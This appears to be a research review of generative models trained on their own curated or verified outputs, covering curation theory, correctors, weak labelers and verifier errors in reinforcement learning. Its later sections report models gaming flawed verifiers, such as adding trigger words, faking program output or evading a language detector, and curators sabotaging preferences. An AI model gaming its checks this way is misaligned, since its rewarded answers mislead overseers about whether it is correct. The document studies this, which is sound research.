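Many outputs can't be checked for truth, and people choose the ones they like. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four versions of an image, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB is made up of such enlarged images. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when each new model trains on such choices.

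In their theory, every output x has a reward r(x). A curator sees K candidates and picks each one with a probability proportional to e^r(x). If K is large, each round multiplies the probability of every output by e^r(x) and rescales the total to 1. After t rounds, the model's distribution is therefore proportional to

p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x)),

where p₀ is the original distribution.

Small preferences compound quickly under this formula. Suppose half of a model's images have warm colours and half have cool ones, and the warm ones have a reward 0.1 higher. Given one of each, a curator would pick the warm image only 52.5% of the time, which few people would notice. After 50 rounds, warm images would outnumber cool ones by 148 to 1.

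The formula also describes the result of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a model on people's preferences. That method normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Curating for t rounds has the same effect as training with a penalty that shrinks toward zero in proportion to 1/t. The process is slower with fewer candidates, because choosing among K candidates can make an output at most K times as likely in one round.

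Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward (measured as e^r) rises in every round, by an amount that depends on how much rewards vary among the model's outputs. It approaches the highest reward that the original model could produce, and the variation in reward goes to zero. The model converges to the original distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward, so variety remains only among those outputs. The theorem of Yi and colleagues can't show this loss of variety, because their model generates data with the correct amount of noise in every round.

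The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model produced almost nothing but aeroplanes after ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but classifiers are more confident about some classes than others, and the classes' shares became increasingly unequal.

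The shares stayed roughly equal when real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model trained on such a mix can drift from the real data. The limit applies when the curated share of the training data is below 1/K, where K is the number of candidates. With four candidates, that threshold is 25%, and at a curated share of 10%, no output can become more than 1.5 times as likely as it is in the real data.

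### Curators who disagree, and curators who sabotage

Real curators have different tastes, and Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, let ratings vary between people and from moment to moment. When there are many candidates to choose from, the loop then favours the outputs with the highest average of e^rating, which gives strong enthusiasm much more weight than mild approval.

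Suppose everyone gives a bland image a rating of 1, while a third of people give a divisive image a 3 and the rest give it a 0. The averages of e^rating are 2.7 for the bland image and 7.4 for the divisive one. The divisive image takes over, although two thirds of people prefer the bland one. This result depends on the model drawing a separate opinion for each candidate, as if a different person had rated each one. If a single person compared all the candidates in a large set, both images would survive, since each group would keep choosing its favourite.

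Zhao and colleagues also show that a loop trained only on curated output converges but is unstable. If two kinds of output are nearly tied, a tiny change in the ratings can decide which one takes over completely. Adding data from a fixed reference, such as real data or the original model's output, solves this problem. When the reference share is above 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of candidates, each round is a contraction, so the loop has a single end point that moves only slightly when the ratings change slightly. This threshold, which Ferbach and colleagues also found, is 50% for two candidates and 75% for four. It is sufficient for stability, so a loop with less reference data may also be stable.

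Some curators may try to damage the model, for example on behalf of a competitor. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study the case where some curators are malicious and have their own reward function. Whether the model still moves towards what genuine users like depends on the covariance between the two groups' rewards. If it is positive, the average reward of genuine users keeps rising, and the malicious curators at most slow the rise. If it is negative, the average reward of genuine users can fluctuate or fall.

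In Wei and Zhang's experiments on CIFAR-10, the effect of errors in users' preferences depended on which preferences were wrong. The simulated users ranked the ten classes, with aeroplanes first. When Wei and Zhang reversed 20% of the recorded preferences at random, the model still produced a fair number of images from the two favourite classes, though the outcome varied a lot from run to run. When they chose which 20% to reverse to do the most harm, the model produced mainly images from the three least popular classes. The images did not look much worse, so a check of image quality could easily miss the problem.

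Real data gave only partial protection. They moved the output towards the mix of classes in the real photographs, but did not make the model produce more of what users wanted. Real data contain no information about users' preferences, so they can't replace what the saboteurs removed.

### Verifiers who see only part of the data

A verifier can be honest and careful but still have too narrow a view. A hospital that filters synthetic scans by comparing them with its own patients' scans may reject those showing a rare condition it has never treated. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) analyse this situation with Gaussian models that re-estimate both the mean and the spread every round. The verifier keeps a fixed share of the outputs, those closest to a local target.

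In the main case, data from every round accumulate. This keeps the variance from vanishing when there is no selection, but only slows its decline when there is. With selection, the mean moves to the local target and the variance goes to zero. In round t, new data make up about 1/t of the total. If selection lowers their variance by a share ψ, the variance of the whole dataset falls by a fraction of about ψ/t. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, and the remaining variance shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−ψ). With a ψ of 0.5, a tenth of the variance remains after 100 rounds and a hundredth after 10,000.

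Keeping a fixed share of the outputs reduces variety much faster than applying a fixed standard. Suppose a one-dimensional Gaussian model trains only on accepted data, with a verifier centred on the model's mean. If the verifier keeps the half of the outputs closest to the mean, the model loses 86% of its variance in every round, however narrow it has already become. If the verifier accepts everything within two original standard deviations of the mean, the model loses 23% of its variance in the first round but less than 3% in the tenth, because by then few outputs fall outside the limits.

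The theorem assumes that the verifier scores outputs by their closeness to a single point. Not every selection method does this, so Qiao and colleagues compared several methods on image models. They divided the real images unevenly among ten parties, and each method selected a quarter of the generated images in every round. The table gives FID (lower is better) after ten rounds. STL-10 is another set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and CelebA contains faces.

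| Selection method | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Closest to the average local image | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Best match to the variation among local images | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Representatives of clusters of generated images | 102 | 89 | 87 |
| Closest to a reference averaged over all parties | 85 | 69 | 75 |
| Scores from all parties combined | 71 | 65 | 69 |

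On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, both methods that relied on local images did worse than random selection. The clustering method did slightly better than random, probably because it looks for variety among the generated images instead of comparing them with a biased sample. On faces, all the methods beat random selection. Qiao and colleagues point out that faces share a lot of structure, so even a biased collection shows what a face should look like. When each party held a representative sample of the photographs, selection based on local images did reduce collapse.

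The two best methods use information from all ten parties. The parties exchange artificial data rather than their own images. These data lie partway between each party's own distribution and a common estimate, which the parties refine over several rounds. Qiao and colleagues warn that if most of the parties have the same bias, the common estimate will have it too.

### Several models that feed one another

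On the web, models train on one another's outputs, and each model's users may want something different. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two such models in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*. Each learns from a mixture of real data, its own outputs and the other's outputs. If the share of real data is large enough in every round, both models converge. Compared with training on real data alone, how well each model finally satisfies its users then changes by an amount at most proportional to the share of synthetic data.

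For a single model, more curation brings the outputs closer to what its curators want. With two models, it can do the opposite, most obviously when the curators' tastes conflict. Zhang and colleagues trained two image models on CIFAR-10, one for users who preferred warm colours and one for users who preferred cool ones. Each model's training data was initially half real and half curated, and the researchers then added curated data to the warm model's training set until it made up 60% of the total. This raised the warm model's score with its own users when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but lowered the score when the share was larger, because much of the added data then pulled the model away from warm colours.

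Shared data can also change a model in ways its usual tests miss. In another experiment, one small language model summarized long articles and another paraphrased short texts, and each trained entirely on data from the other's domain. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but each improved on the other's kind of text.

Curation can make a model worse even when its direct effect is helpful. For example, a captioning model and an image model might train on each other's output, with curators choosing captions that are slightly more accurate (+1 on some scale) but much shorter (−2). The image model learns from the shorter captions and produces vaguer images, which the captioning model then trains on. If each unit of lost length lowers the captioning model's accuracy by 0.8 units, the model gains 1 unit of accuracy directly from curation and loses 1.6 through the image model. Its accuracy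 ends up 0.6 units lower than without the extra curation.

Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example with the same kind of reversal. The feedback in their example is so strong that the two models would keep moving further from the balance point if they kept retraining. The feedback in the captioning case is weaker and the loop settles down, but the reversal still happens. The loss reaches the captioning model only after the image model has retrained, so a test right after the first round of curation would show only the gain.

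## Correcting outputs and adding fresh answers

If a verifier can only accept or reject outputs, the training data will lack answers to any question that the generator gets wrong on every attempt. A developer can supply those answers by correcting a failed output or getting a fresh answer from another source. Both methods add content that selection alone can't, because the generator didn't produce it.

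Suppose a model animates a crawling figure and one knee sinks through the floor. A verifier would discard the whole animation, while a corrector would raise the knee and keep the rest.

### What correction does to the data

Gillman, Freeman and colleagues analysed loops of this kind in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*. In every round, a model trains on the original real data plus λ synthetic examples for each real one. Before training, a correction function of strength γ shifts the synthetic data towards what the best possible model of the same type would produce. The corrected data then have the distribution

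(p_model + γ·p_best) / (1 + γ).

The larger γ is, the more of the data seem to come from the best model. If γ is 0, nothing changes, and if it is 1, the data look as though half came from the current model and half from the best one. The formula describes the whole dataset, while a practical corrector changes one example at a time. Gillman and colleagues give a condition under which the two are equivalent.

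Their theorem bounds the distance between the current model's parameters and the best ones. If the first model is already close and λ is small enough, each round multiplies this distance by at most ρ/(1 + γ), apart from some error due to limited data. Here ρ is the factor without correction, which equals λ/(1 − λ) when the best model reproduces the real data exactly. With λ = 0.4, for example, ρ is about 0.67, and up to 13% of the starting distance remains after five uncorrected rounds. With γ = 1, the factor falls to 0.33, and at most 0.4% remains. The bound on the sampling error that builds up over many rounds also halves.

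In this case the theorem holds for λ up to 0.5 without correction and close to 1 with near-perfect correction. The limit near 1 probably comes from the method of proof, since perfectly corrected data would be as good as samples from the best model, and adding more of it should do no harm. Gillman and colleagues conjecture that correction works with more synthetic data, and with a worse initial model, than they could prove.

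Any γ above 0 improves the bound, so a weak corrector is still better than none. But the theory assumes that the corrector always moves the data towards the right target, and a real corrector's target may be slightly wrong. If the model is again Gaussian, for example, the true mean might be 0 and the corrector's target 0.3. When half of each round's training data are real and γ is 1, the model's mean settles at 0.1. In the loop that Yi and colleagues studied, which used the real data only once, the mean would have settled at 0.3.

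Adding real data in every round therefore reduces the corrector's error but does not eliminate it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves a related result for mixtures of real and synthetic data. If the synthetic data differ from the real data, some of the damage remains unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, so correcting synthetic data helps only to the extent that it removes that difference.

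### A physics simulator as the corrector

Gillman and colleagues first tried a crude corrector on handwritten digits. They sorted the real images of each digit into 16 clusters and replaced every generated image with the nearest cluster average. After 50 rounds of training with 1.5 synthetic images for each real one, the model trained without correction produced many illegible digits, while the one trained with correction still produced readable digits. The corrected data contained at most 160 different images, so most of the variety must have come from the real images included in every round.

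Their main experiment used a model that turns a text description into the movements of a human figure. Models like this often make feet slide, float or pass through the ground. The corrector was an existing controller that imitates a given movement inside a physics simulator, where only physically possible movements can happen. The team compared training on real data alone, real data plus raw synthetic data, and real data plus corrected synthetic data. They ran each version for 50 rounds, with between 64 and 2,794 real movements.

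Correction made the clearest difference when the model trained on 64 real movements and 64 synthetic ones. Without it, the generated movements drifted away from real ones on measures of quality and variety, and the model stopped getting better at following the descriptions, while the corrected model kept improving. With 2,794 real movements and one synthetic movement for every four real ones, training without correction did less damage, so correction made less difference. Corrected training generally gave better results across 17 combinations of dataset size and synthetic share.

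The simulator was far from the ideal corrector in the theorem. It enforced the laws of physics but had no access to the text, so it couldn't fix a physically plausible walk when the text described a jump. It still prevented collapse, but the corrected models did only about as well as the model trained on real data alone.

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025) extended the same idea in *PARC*. They started with 14 minutes of recorded parkour and had a model generate movements across new terrain. A controller then learned to perform these movements in simulation, and its successful performances joined the training data. Both the generator and the controller improved over four rounds, with the controller completing 27% of test movements in the first round and 68% in the fourth. Xu and colleagues discarded the failures, so their method combines repair with rejection.

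By the fourth round, the generator's movements ended much closer to their targets, and it could combine skills in ways that weren't in the recordings, such as jumping a gap and catching a ledge. The share of frames with unnaturally abrupt motion fell from 10.7% in the first round to 4.4% in the second and 2.7% in the fourth. It was 18.7% for a model trained on uncorrected movements from the first round. But that model's movements passed through the terrain slightly less than the second-round model's did, perhaps because a separate filter had already screened for this fault.

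Although the controller learned from the generator's output, it could still check that output because the simulated physics stayed the same throughout. Impossible jumps failed no matter how many the generator produced.

Training can also account for the flaws that remain in repaired data. *Ambient Dataloops* (2026) describes a method that restores a noisy dataset over several rounds. Each round stops the restoration early and trains the next model on the results, treating them as less noisy rather than clean. Too many rounds, or removing noise too quickly, can make the model worse.

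The main obstacle to correction, as Gillman and colleagues acknowledge, is that many tasks have no corrector; no simulator can repair a weak essay, for example. For text, developers have had more success by modifying human writing. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) proposes resampling only the tokens that a language model predicts with high probability, which leaves the unusual parts of the text as people wrote them. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which examines a single round of training, found that most of the benefit came from rephrased natural text. Textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch often made the new model worse, even when natural text made up a large part of the mix.

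### Fresh answers for failed questions

In maths and programming, the usual approach has been to let a model write many solutions and train it on the correct ones. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, did this with four language models. Most of the gain came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. The models kept solving the easy problems, so solutions to hard ones became rare in the training data. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that handle images and text. The original problems were spread evenly across five levels of difficulty, but the easiest level made up 51.1% of the self-generated data and the hardest almost disappeared.

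Ding and colleagues added a reference solution for every problem that a model had failed on all its attempts, and the models did better than with filtering alone. They then tried giving hints instead, such as the final answer or the first few steps, and had the model write the rest. The hints also reduced the plateau, and took less computation than sampling the hard problems over and over.

Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, analysed how good the outside answers have to be. Their algorithm repeats four steps on a fixed set of prompts:

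1. The current model writes k answers to each prompt.
2. A quality check looks for a correct answer among the k. If it finds one, that answer joins the training data.
3. The prompts without a correct answer go to an outside source, called a weak labeler, which returns one answer to each. At least a share β of these answers must be correct, but nobody checks them, so the wrong ones join the training data too.
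4. A new model trains on everything collected so far.

If β is above zero, the model's accuracy on these prompts approaches 100%. In each round, the labeler correctly answers at least a fraction β of the unsolved prompts, which removes them from the list. Once a correct answer is in the training data, the next model gives it with probability at least β. With enough attempts, the model almost certainly produces it again, and another copy is added after the check. This repeats in every later round until the correct copies outweigh the earlier wrong answers.

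The number of rounds needed for a final error rate of at most ε grows as log(1/ε)/β. The table gives numbers that are enough, according to the theorem, for 7,000 prompts and a target of 95% accuracy when the outside answers have a total weight of ε in each round.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of training | 58 | 570 |
| Model answers per prompt in each round | 170 | 2,155 |
| Outside answers in total | about 70,000 | about 700,000 |

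The last row assumes that the labeler achieves exactly β. These are worst-case figures, and fewer rounds may be enough. Even so, a labeler ten times weaker requires about ten times as many outside answers and over a hundred times as many model answers.

Amin and colleagues compare their method to boosting, which trains a series of weak classifiers, each only slightly better than guessing, and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. A vote among all the classifiers can then be highly accurate. The new algorithm also concentrates on past failures, but it starts with a strong learner and weak data, and it produces a single model instead of a group that votes.

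### Results on maths and code

Amin and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. The table shows accuracy on test problems outside the training data. Each loop ran for five rounds.

| Training | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 21.9% | 27.4% |
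| One round on human-written solutions | 36.9% | 25.8% |
| Own answers, unchecked | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Own answers, correct ones only | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Correct ones plus weak answers to failed problems | 44.6% | 32.8% |
| Correct ones plus weak answers to random problems | 42.0% | 33.4% |

On GSM8K, filtering turned a loss into a large gain, and adding weak answers to the failed problems raised accuracy by another 7.5 percentage points. Weak answers to random problems added 4.9 points, so most of the 7.5-point gain didn't depend on choosing the failed problems. The remaining 2.6 points could be chance, since the test has about 1,300 problems, but choosing the failed problems also gave better results on the 7,000 training problems (57.4% against 54.2%). In another version, accuracy still reached 43.8% even though half of the weak answers were wrong.

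On MBPP, the weak answers raised accuracy on the training problems from 62.6% to 69.0% but made no clear difference on the test. With only 374 training problems, the model may have had too little variety to learn from. The human-written solutions led to 92.5% accuracy on the training problems but 25.8% on the test, which suggests that the model mostly memorised them.

The weak labeler in these experiments was the original Gemma 2 2B rather than a truly outside source, and it had a fixed budget of attempts in each round. The team used the known answers or tests to pick out its correct responses, and then added wrong ones. The loop with weak answers therefore had more attempts at the problems than the loop with filtering only, which probably explains part of its lead. The experiments show that extra attempts and an answer key help, but they didn't test whether mediocre answers from people would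 help too.

### How little outside help is enough

Amin and colleagues call the requirements of their theorem "nearly minimal". That is a fair description of the requirement that β be above zero, because no training method could find the correct answers if the first model and every outside answer were always wrong. But the theorem also requires a perfect quality check and a labeler that keeps succeeding as the prompts get harder, neither of which is a small requirement.

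An imperfect filter can be good enough for a single round of training, but this algorithm magnifies the filter's mistakes because only one of many answers to a prompt has to pass. Suppose the filter accepts 1% of wrong answers, independently of one another. If the model gets all 170 answers to a prompt wrong, there is an 82% chance that at least one passes. The prompt then counts as solved, so it doesn't go to the labeler in that round, and the wrong answer gains weight in the training data. Amin and colleagues leave imperfect filters to future work.

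The labeler must reach the share β on any set of prompts, including whatever remains after many rounds. Taken literally, a labeler given a single prompt must answer it correctly, since a wrong answer would make the share zero. For a target of 95%, the labeler only has to keep reaching β until a few hundred of the 7,000 prompts are left, but by then the remaining prompts are ones it has already failed many times.

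Amin and colleagues expect that people who had solved the easiest coding problems would have much less success with the rest. However, they argue that the model also improves, so people can repair its nearly correct solutions instead of starting from scratch. This makes a steady β more plausible, but it also means that the outside answers come partly from the model. In the experiments, the labeler could make more attempts at each problem as the list got shorter. Its accuracy held steady on GSM8K but fell on MBPP.

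The advantage of Amin and colleagues' algorithm is that it only has to check the model's answers, which they argue are easier to check automatically than human answers. If the quality check also worked on human answers, the loop would hardly be necessary, because a developer could keep sending the unsolved prompts to the labeler, save the correct answers and train once at the end. Amin and colleagues point out that this would take a similar number of rounds of labelling.

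Outside answers may not be enough without a check, even if they are always correct. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers whose training labels come partly from the truth and partly from the previous model, with no sign of which is which. Standard training, which picks the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the data, can stall once more than half of the new labels come from models. Suppose the first dataset lacks a rare case and the first model guesses its label wrong. Later models repeat the mistake in the labels they supply. If 60% of the new labels come from models, there is a 20% chance that the wrong labels will always outnumber the correct ones.

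Other training methods avoid the problem. One uses the fact that a label must be genuine if it differs from the answer the previous model would have given. This method reaches the truth even if very few labels are genuine, as long as some are. But it relies on genuine labels always being correct, and a weak labeler's answers are sometimes wrong.

Later work on language models has used much stronger outside help. In *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning and added outside solutions only for questions it failed on every attempt. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and the team kept only those that matched the known answers. With 8,640 such solutions, the model averaged 52.6% on six benchmarks, higher than versions trained by reinforcement learning alone or on a full set of about 46,000 solutions.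 This result supports concentrating outside help on the hardest questions, but it doesn't show that weak, unchecked help would be enough.

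## Why a verifier's error rate does not settle the outcome

Reinforcement learning splits the loop of generating, checking and retraining into hundreds or thousands of small steps. The model writes several answers to a question, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the training algorithm makes accepted answers slightly more likely and rejected ones slightly less. The updated model then answers the next questions. The model also adapts to the verifier at every step, so if the verifier has a weakness, the model can learn to exploit it within a few dozen steps.

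Developers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when the verifier is an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer. A common algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same question. Suppose the verifier accepts three of eight answers, with acceptance counted as 1 and rejection as 0. The average verdict is 0.375, and GRPO subtracts this from each verdict and divides by the standard deviation, 0.48. Accepted answers score +1.29 and rejected ones −0.77. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the verdicts on that question.

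### Random errors and Youden's index

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this process responds to random errors. They assume that the true- and false-acceptance rates, φ and ψ, are the same whatever else is in an answer. Because GRPO compares answers with one another, only the gap between these rates affects the direction of learning:

J = φ − ψ.

This is Youden's index. On average, a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. In the simplest case, the model's error rate p then changes at the rate

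dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything after the minus sign is positive except J, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is above zero, the error rate falls towards zero. If J is exactly zero, the model drifts without improving. If J is below zero, wrong answers take over, which Rad and colleagues call anti-learning. A small positive J only slows learning: at 0.5, training takes roughly twice as long as with an oracle. The model must get a question right occasionally, though, or there is nothing to reinforce.

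To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of new problems before training. The table shows the results after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs.

| φ | ψ | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
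| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The formula may explain why the two verifiers with a J of 0.3 gave different results. When most answers are wrong, a verifier that accepts very little has a small σ, so each acceptance has a larger effect. Late in training, when most answers are right, the verifier that never rejects a correct answer has the advantage under the formula.

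The runs were too short to show whether the models with noisy verifiers would eventually catch up. They may never catch up if the developer adds the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. Rad and colleagues show that, with this penalty, the model settles at a balance point that depends on J, so extra training does not remove the gap.

### Why the breakdown point is a different test

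The verifier that accepted every correct program and 70% of the wrong ones has a breakdown point of 0.59, and the model's error rate was 0.87. A single round of filtered training would fail under these conditions in a two-class problem, but reinforcement learning still improved the model.

The classifier in the theorem of Feng and colleagues is trained on one filtered dataset and learns whichever label is in the majority. Reinforcement learning draws new answers from the model after each update, so each update only has to raise the share of correct answers a little. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are correct, and that the verifier accepts 60% of correct answers (φ = 0.6) and 40% of wrong ones (ψ = 0.4). Of the accepted answers, 86% are wrong, but the share of correct ones has risen from 10% to 14%. If the next model reproduces that share and the verifier filters its answers in the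 same way, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of φ/ψ, or 1.5, in every round, and correct answers are in the majority after six rounds. GRPO also raises the share of correct answers, but at a different rate.

The comparison reverses for a verifier that is worse than chance. If φ is 0.4 and ψ is 0.6, the breakdown point is 0.4, so one round of filtered training still works for a generator that is wrong only 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the same verifier would make that generator steadily worse.

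### When random errors are not all alike

Other experiments also found that models tolerate a lot of random error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks and sometimes reversed the verdicts on all the answers to a question at once. When they did this 20% of the time, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score without errors. It was about two points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. Each setting had only a few runs, so the true losses could be somewhat larger.

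How the errors were grouped also seemed to matter. Without errors, the model's best score was 90.0%. At an error rate of 10%, it was 89.1% when the verdicts on all answers to a question were reversed together, and 86.4% when verdicts were reversed individually. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, reversing every verdict makes the verifier accept all eight, and their training scores stay at zero. Reversing only one verdict gives that wrong answer a training score of +2.65, which makes the model more likely to repeat it.

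Verifier errors cluster in practice. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined groups of eight answers to about 25,000 maths questions. Within a group, the errors of rule-based checkers had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts were worth only about 1.7 independent ones. Some of this correlation may arise because some questions are harder than others.

Models also differ in how much verifier error they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B was trained with verdicts reversed on 40% of questions. Its score on a maths test rose from 5% to 72%, only four points below the result with correct verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of verdicts were reversed, although J is still 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

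### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Random errors do not depend on anything in an answer except whether it is correct. Systematic errors depend on some other feature, such as a word, a format or the size of a number. *Checking the Checkers* reports a naturally occurring example from Xin's earlier audit, *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), which found that a maths checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. Human reviewers who defer to confident writing would also make systematic errors.

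During training, a model can learn to produce features that trigger false acceptances or to avoid features that trigger false rejections. φ and ψ then change because the model's answers change, even though the verifier's rules stay the same.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added such errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate endless new questions like this and check the answers exactly, so the team could track true accuracy throughout. Training ran for 500 steps, and at each step the model gave four answers to each of 64 questions. Before training, about a fifth of the answers were correct. The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

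| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
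| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors and systematic false rejections only delayed learning. The Qwen results fit this well, but OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after training with random false rejections, so either its delay was long or part of its loss was permanent.

In one test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, even if it was correct, which at first meant rejecting almost all answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that caused the language detector to make errors. Both models then still improved at arithmetic, because correct answers could pass in some form. If a verifier rejected every answer in a subject, the model would learn nothing about that subject.

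Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the models quickly learned to give answers that were close enough to pass. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every answer, right or wrong. Learning then stalled because the verdicts no longer distinguished better answers from worse ones.

### "Certainly" and "python"

Each of the two word rules accepts any answer that contains a particular word, so they seem equally bad. But the models learned the style of answer that goes with the word, as well as the word itself. With "Certainly", they opened with the word, then did the sum step by step, mostly correctly. Accuracy stopped rising as nearly every answer began to pass, but the models kept what they had learned.

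Under the "python" rule, the models wrote a short program and made up its output, since they could not run code. For the sum above, the correct answer is 79.637, but a model trained under this rule gave −033.054. The verifier rewarded this habit every time, and the models lost nearly all of their original ability.

Youden's index cannot account for this collapse. Both word rules accept every correct answer, so φ is 1 and J equals 1 − ψ, which can never be negative. The formula from Rad and colleagues therefore predicts learning or, at worst, drift, but it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers contain code and are all wrong, while 21% of its other answers are right. The verifier accepts only about 6% of all wrong answers, so J is 0.94, which looks excellent. But it accepts every answer with code and only 21% of the rest, so training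 favours writing code, which is also much easier to learn than getting every sum right.

To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues used a measure called conditional advantage. They scored each answer as GRPO would if the verifier were an oracle, and then averaged the scores of the answers that contained the trigger. A positive value means that these answers are right more often than the model's other answers to the same questions. The team trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word triggers, including these four:

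| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage became more common and led to a plateau, even if they were fairly rare at first. Triggers with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common, but rare ones tended to fade away because the model learned to answer correctly without them. When the trigger was "Reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

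The pattern is less reliable for single words. Training with "python" collapsed even though the verifier's false-acceptance rate was very low at the start. The starting model also matters. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python" during training, so the same flaw did not harm it.

A verifier with a lower error rate can produce worse models. When the verifier accepted approximate answers on only one side of the correct value, it made fewer false acceptances at first, but the models did worse, especially OLMo. Errors on both sides roughly cancel out, while errors on one side keep pushing the model's answers too high or too low. Yi and colleagues found a similar drift with a verifier that catches errors in only one direction.

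Making the flaw unreliable helped. When an answer containing "python" had an 80% chance of passing instead of 100%, Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the flaw, probably because once a model gets more than half of its sums right, it passes more often by solving them than by writing code.

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the flawed verifier with an oracle on some steps. Using the oracle on one step in ten was enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. The models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

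The main results held across three random seeds, three training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. They all come from one arithmetic task with deliberately simple flaws, so they show what effects systematic errors can have but not how often real verifiers' errors have them.

### Test suites with natural gaps

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested a verifier with naturally occurring errors. The MBPP programming tasks have about three tests each, and some wrong programs pass all of them. A later project added about 105 more tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 of the tasks, using the original tests in one set of runs and the extra tests in another. Zhang preregistered the main predictions and how large a difference would count as meaningful.

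The weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 percentage points but barely hurt the model's performance. After 400 steps, the model trained on the extra tests was 0.2 points better on new tasks, and the difference was very unlikely to exceed 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow, nor did it grow in 800-step runs with two other models, though for one of those models a moderate rise could have gone undetected.

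On average, then, the leaky tests had the effect that Youden's index predicts for a verifier with a J well above zero. But the results varied widely between tasks. A small check before training, using 16 programs per task from the untrained model, flagged 77 tasks as leaky. On these, 46% of the programs rewarded in training failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Repairing the tests for 18 tasks would remove about half of the false acceptances.

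Some of the extra tests were faulty, so some correct programs failed them. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs that failed an extra test and found that about 48% had real bugs. In 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed an extra test, so the update reinforced only programs that had failed one.

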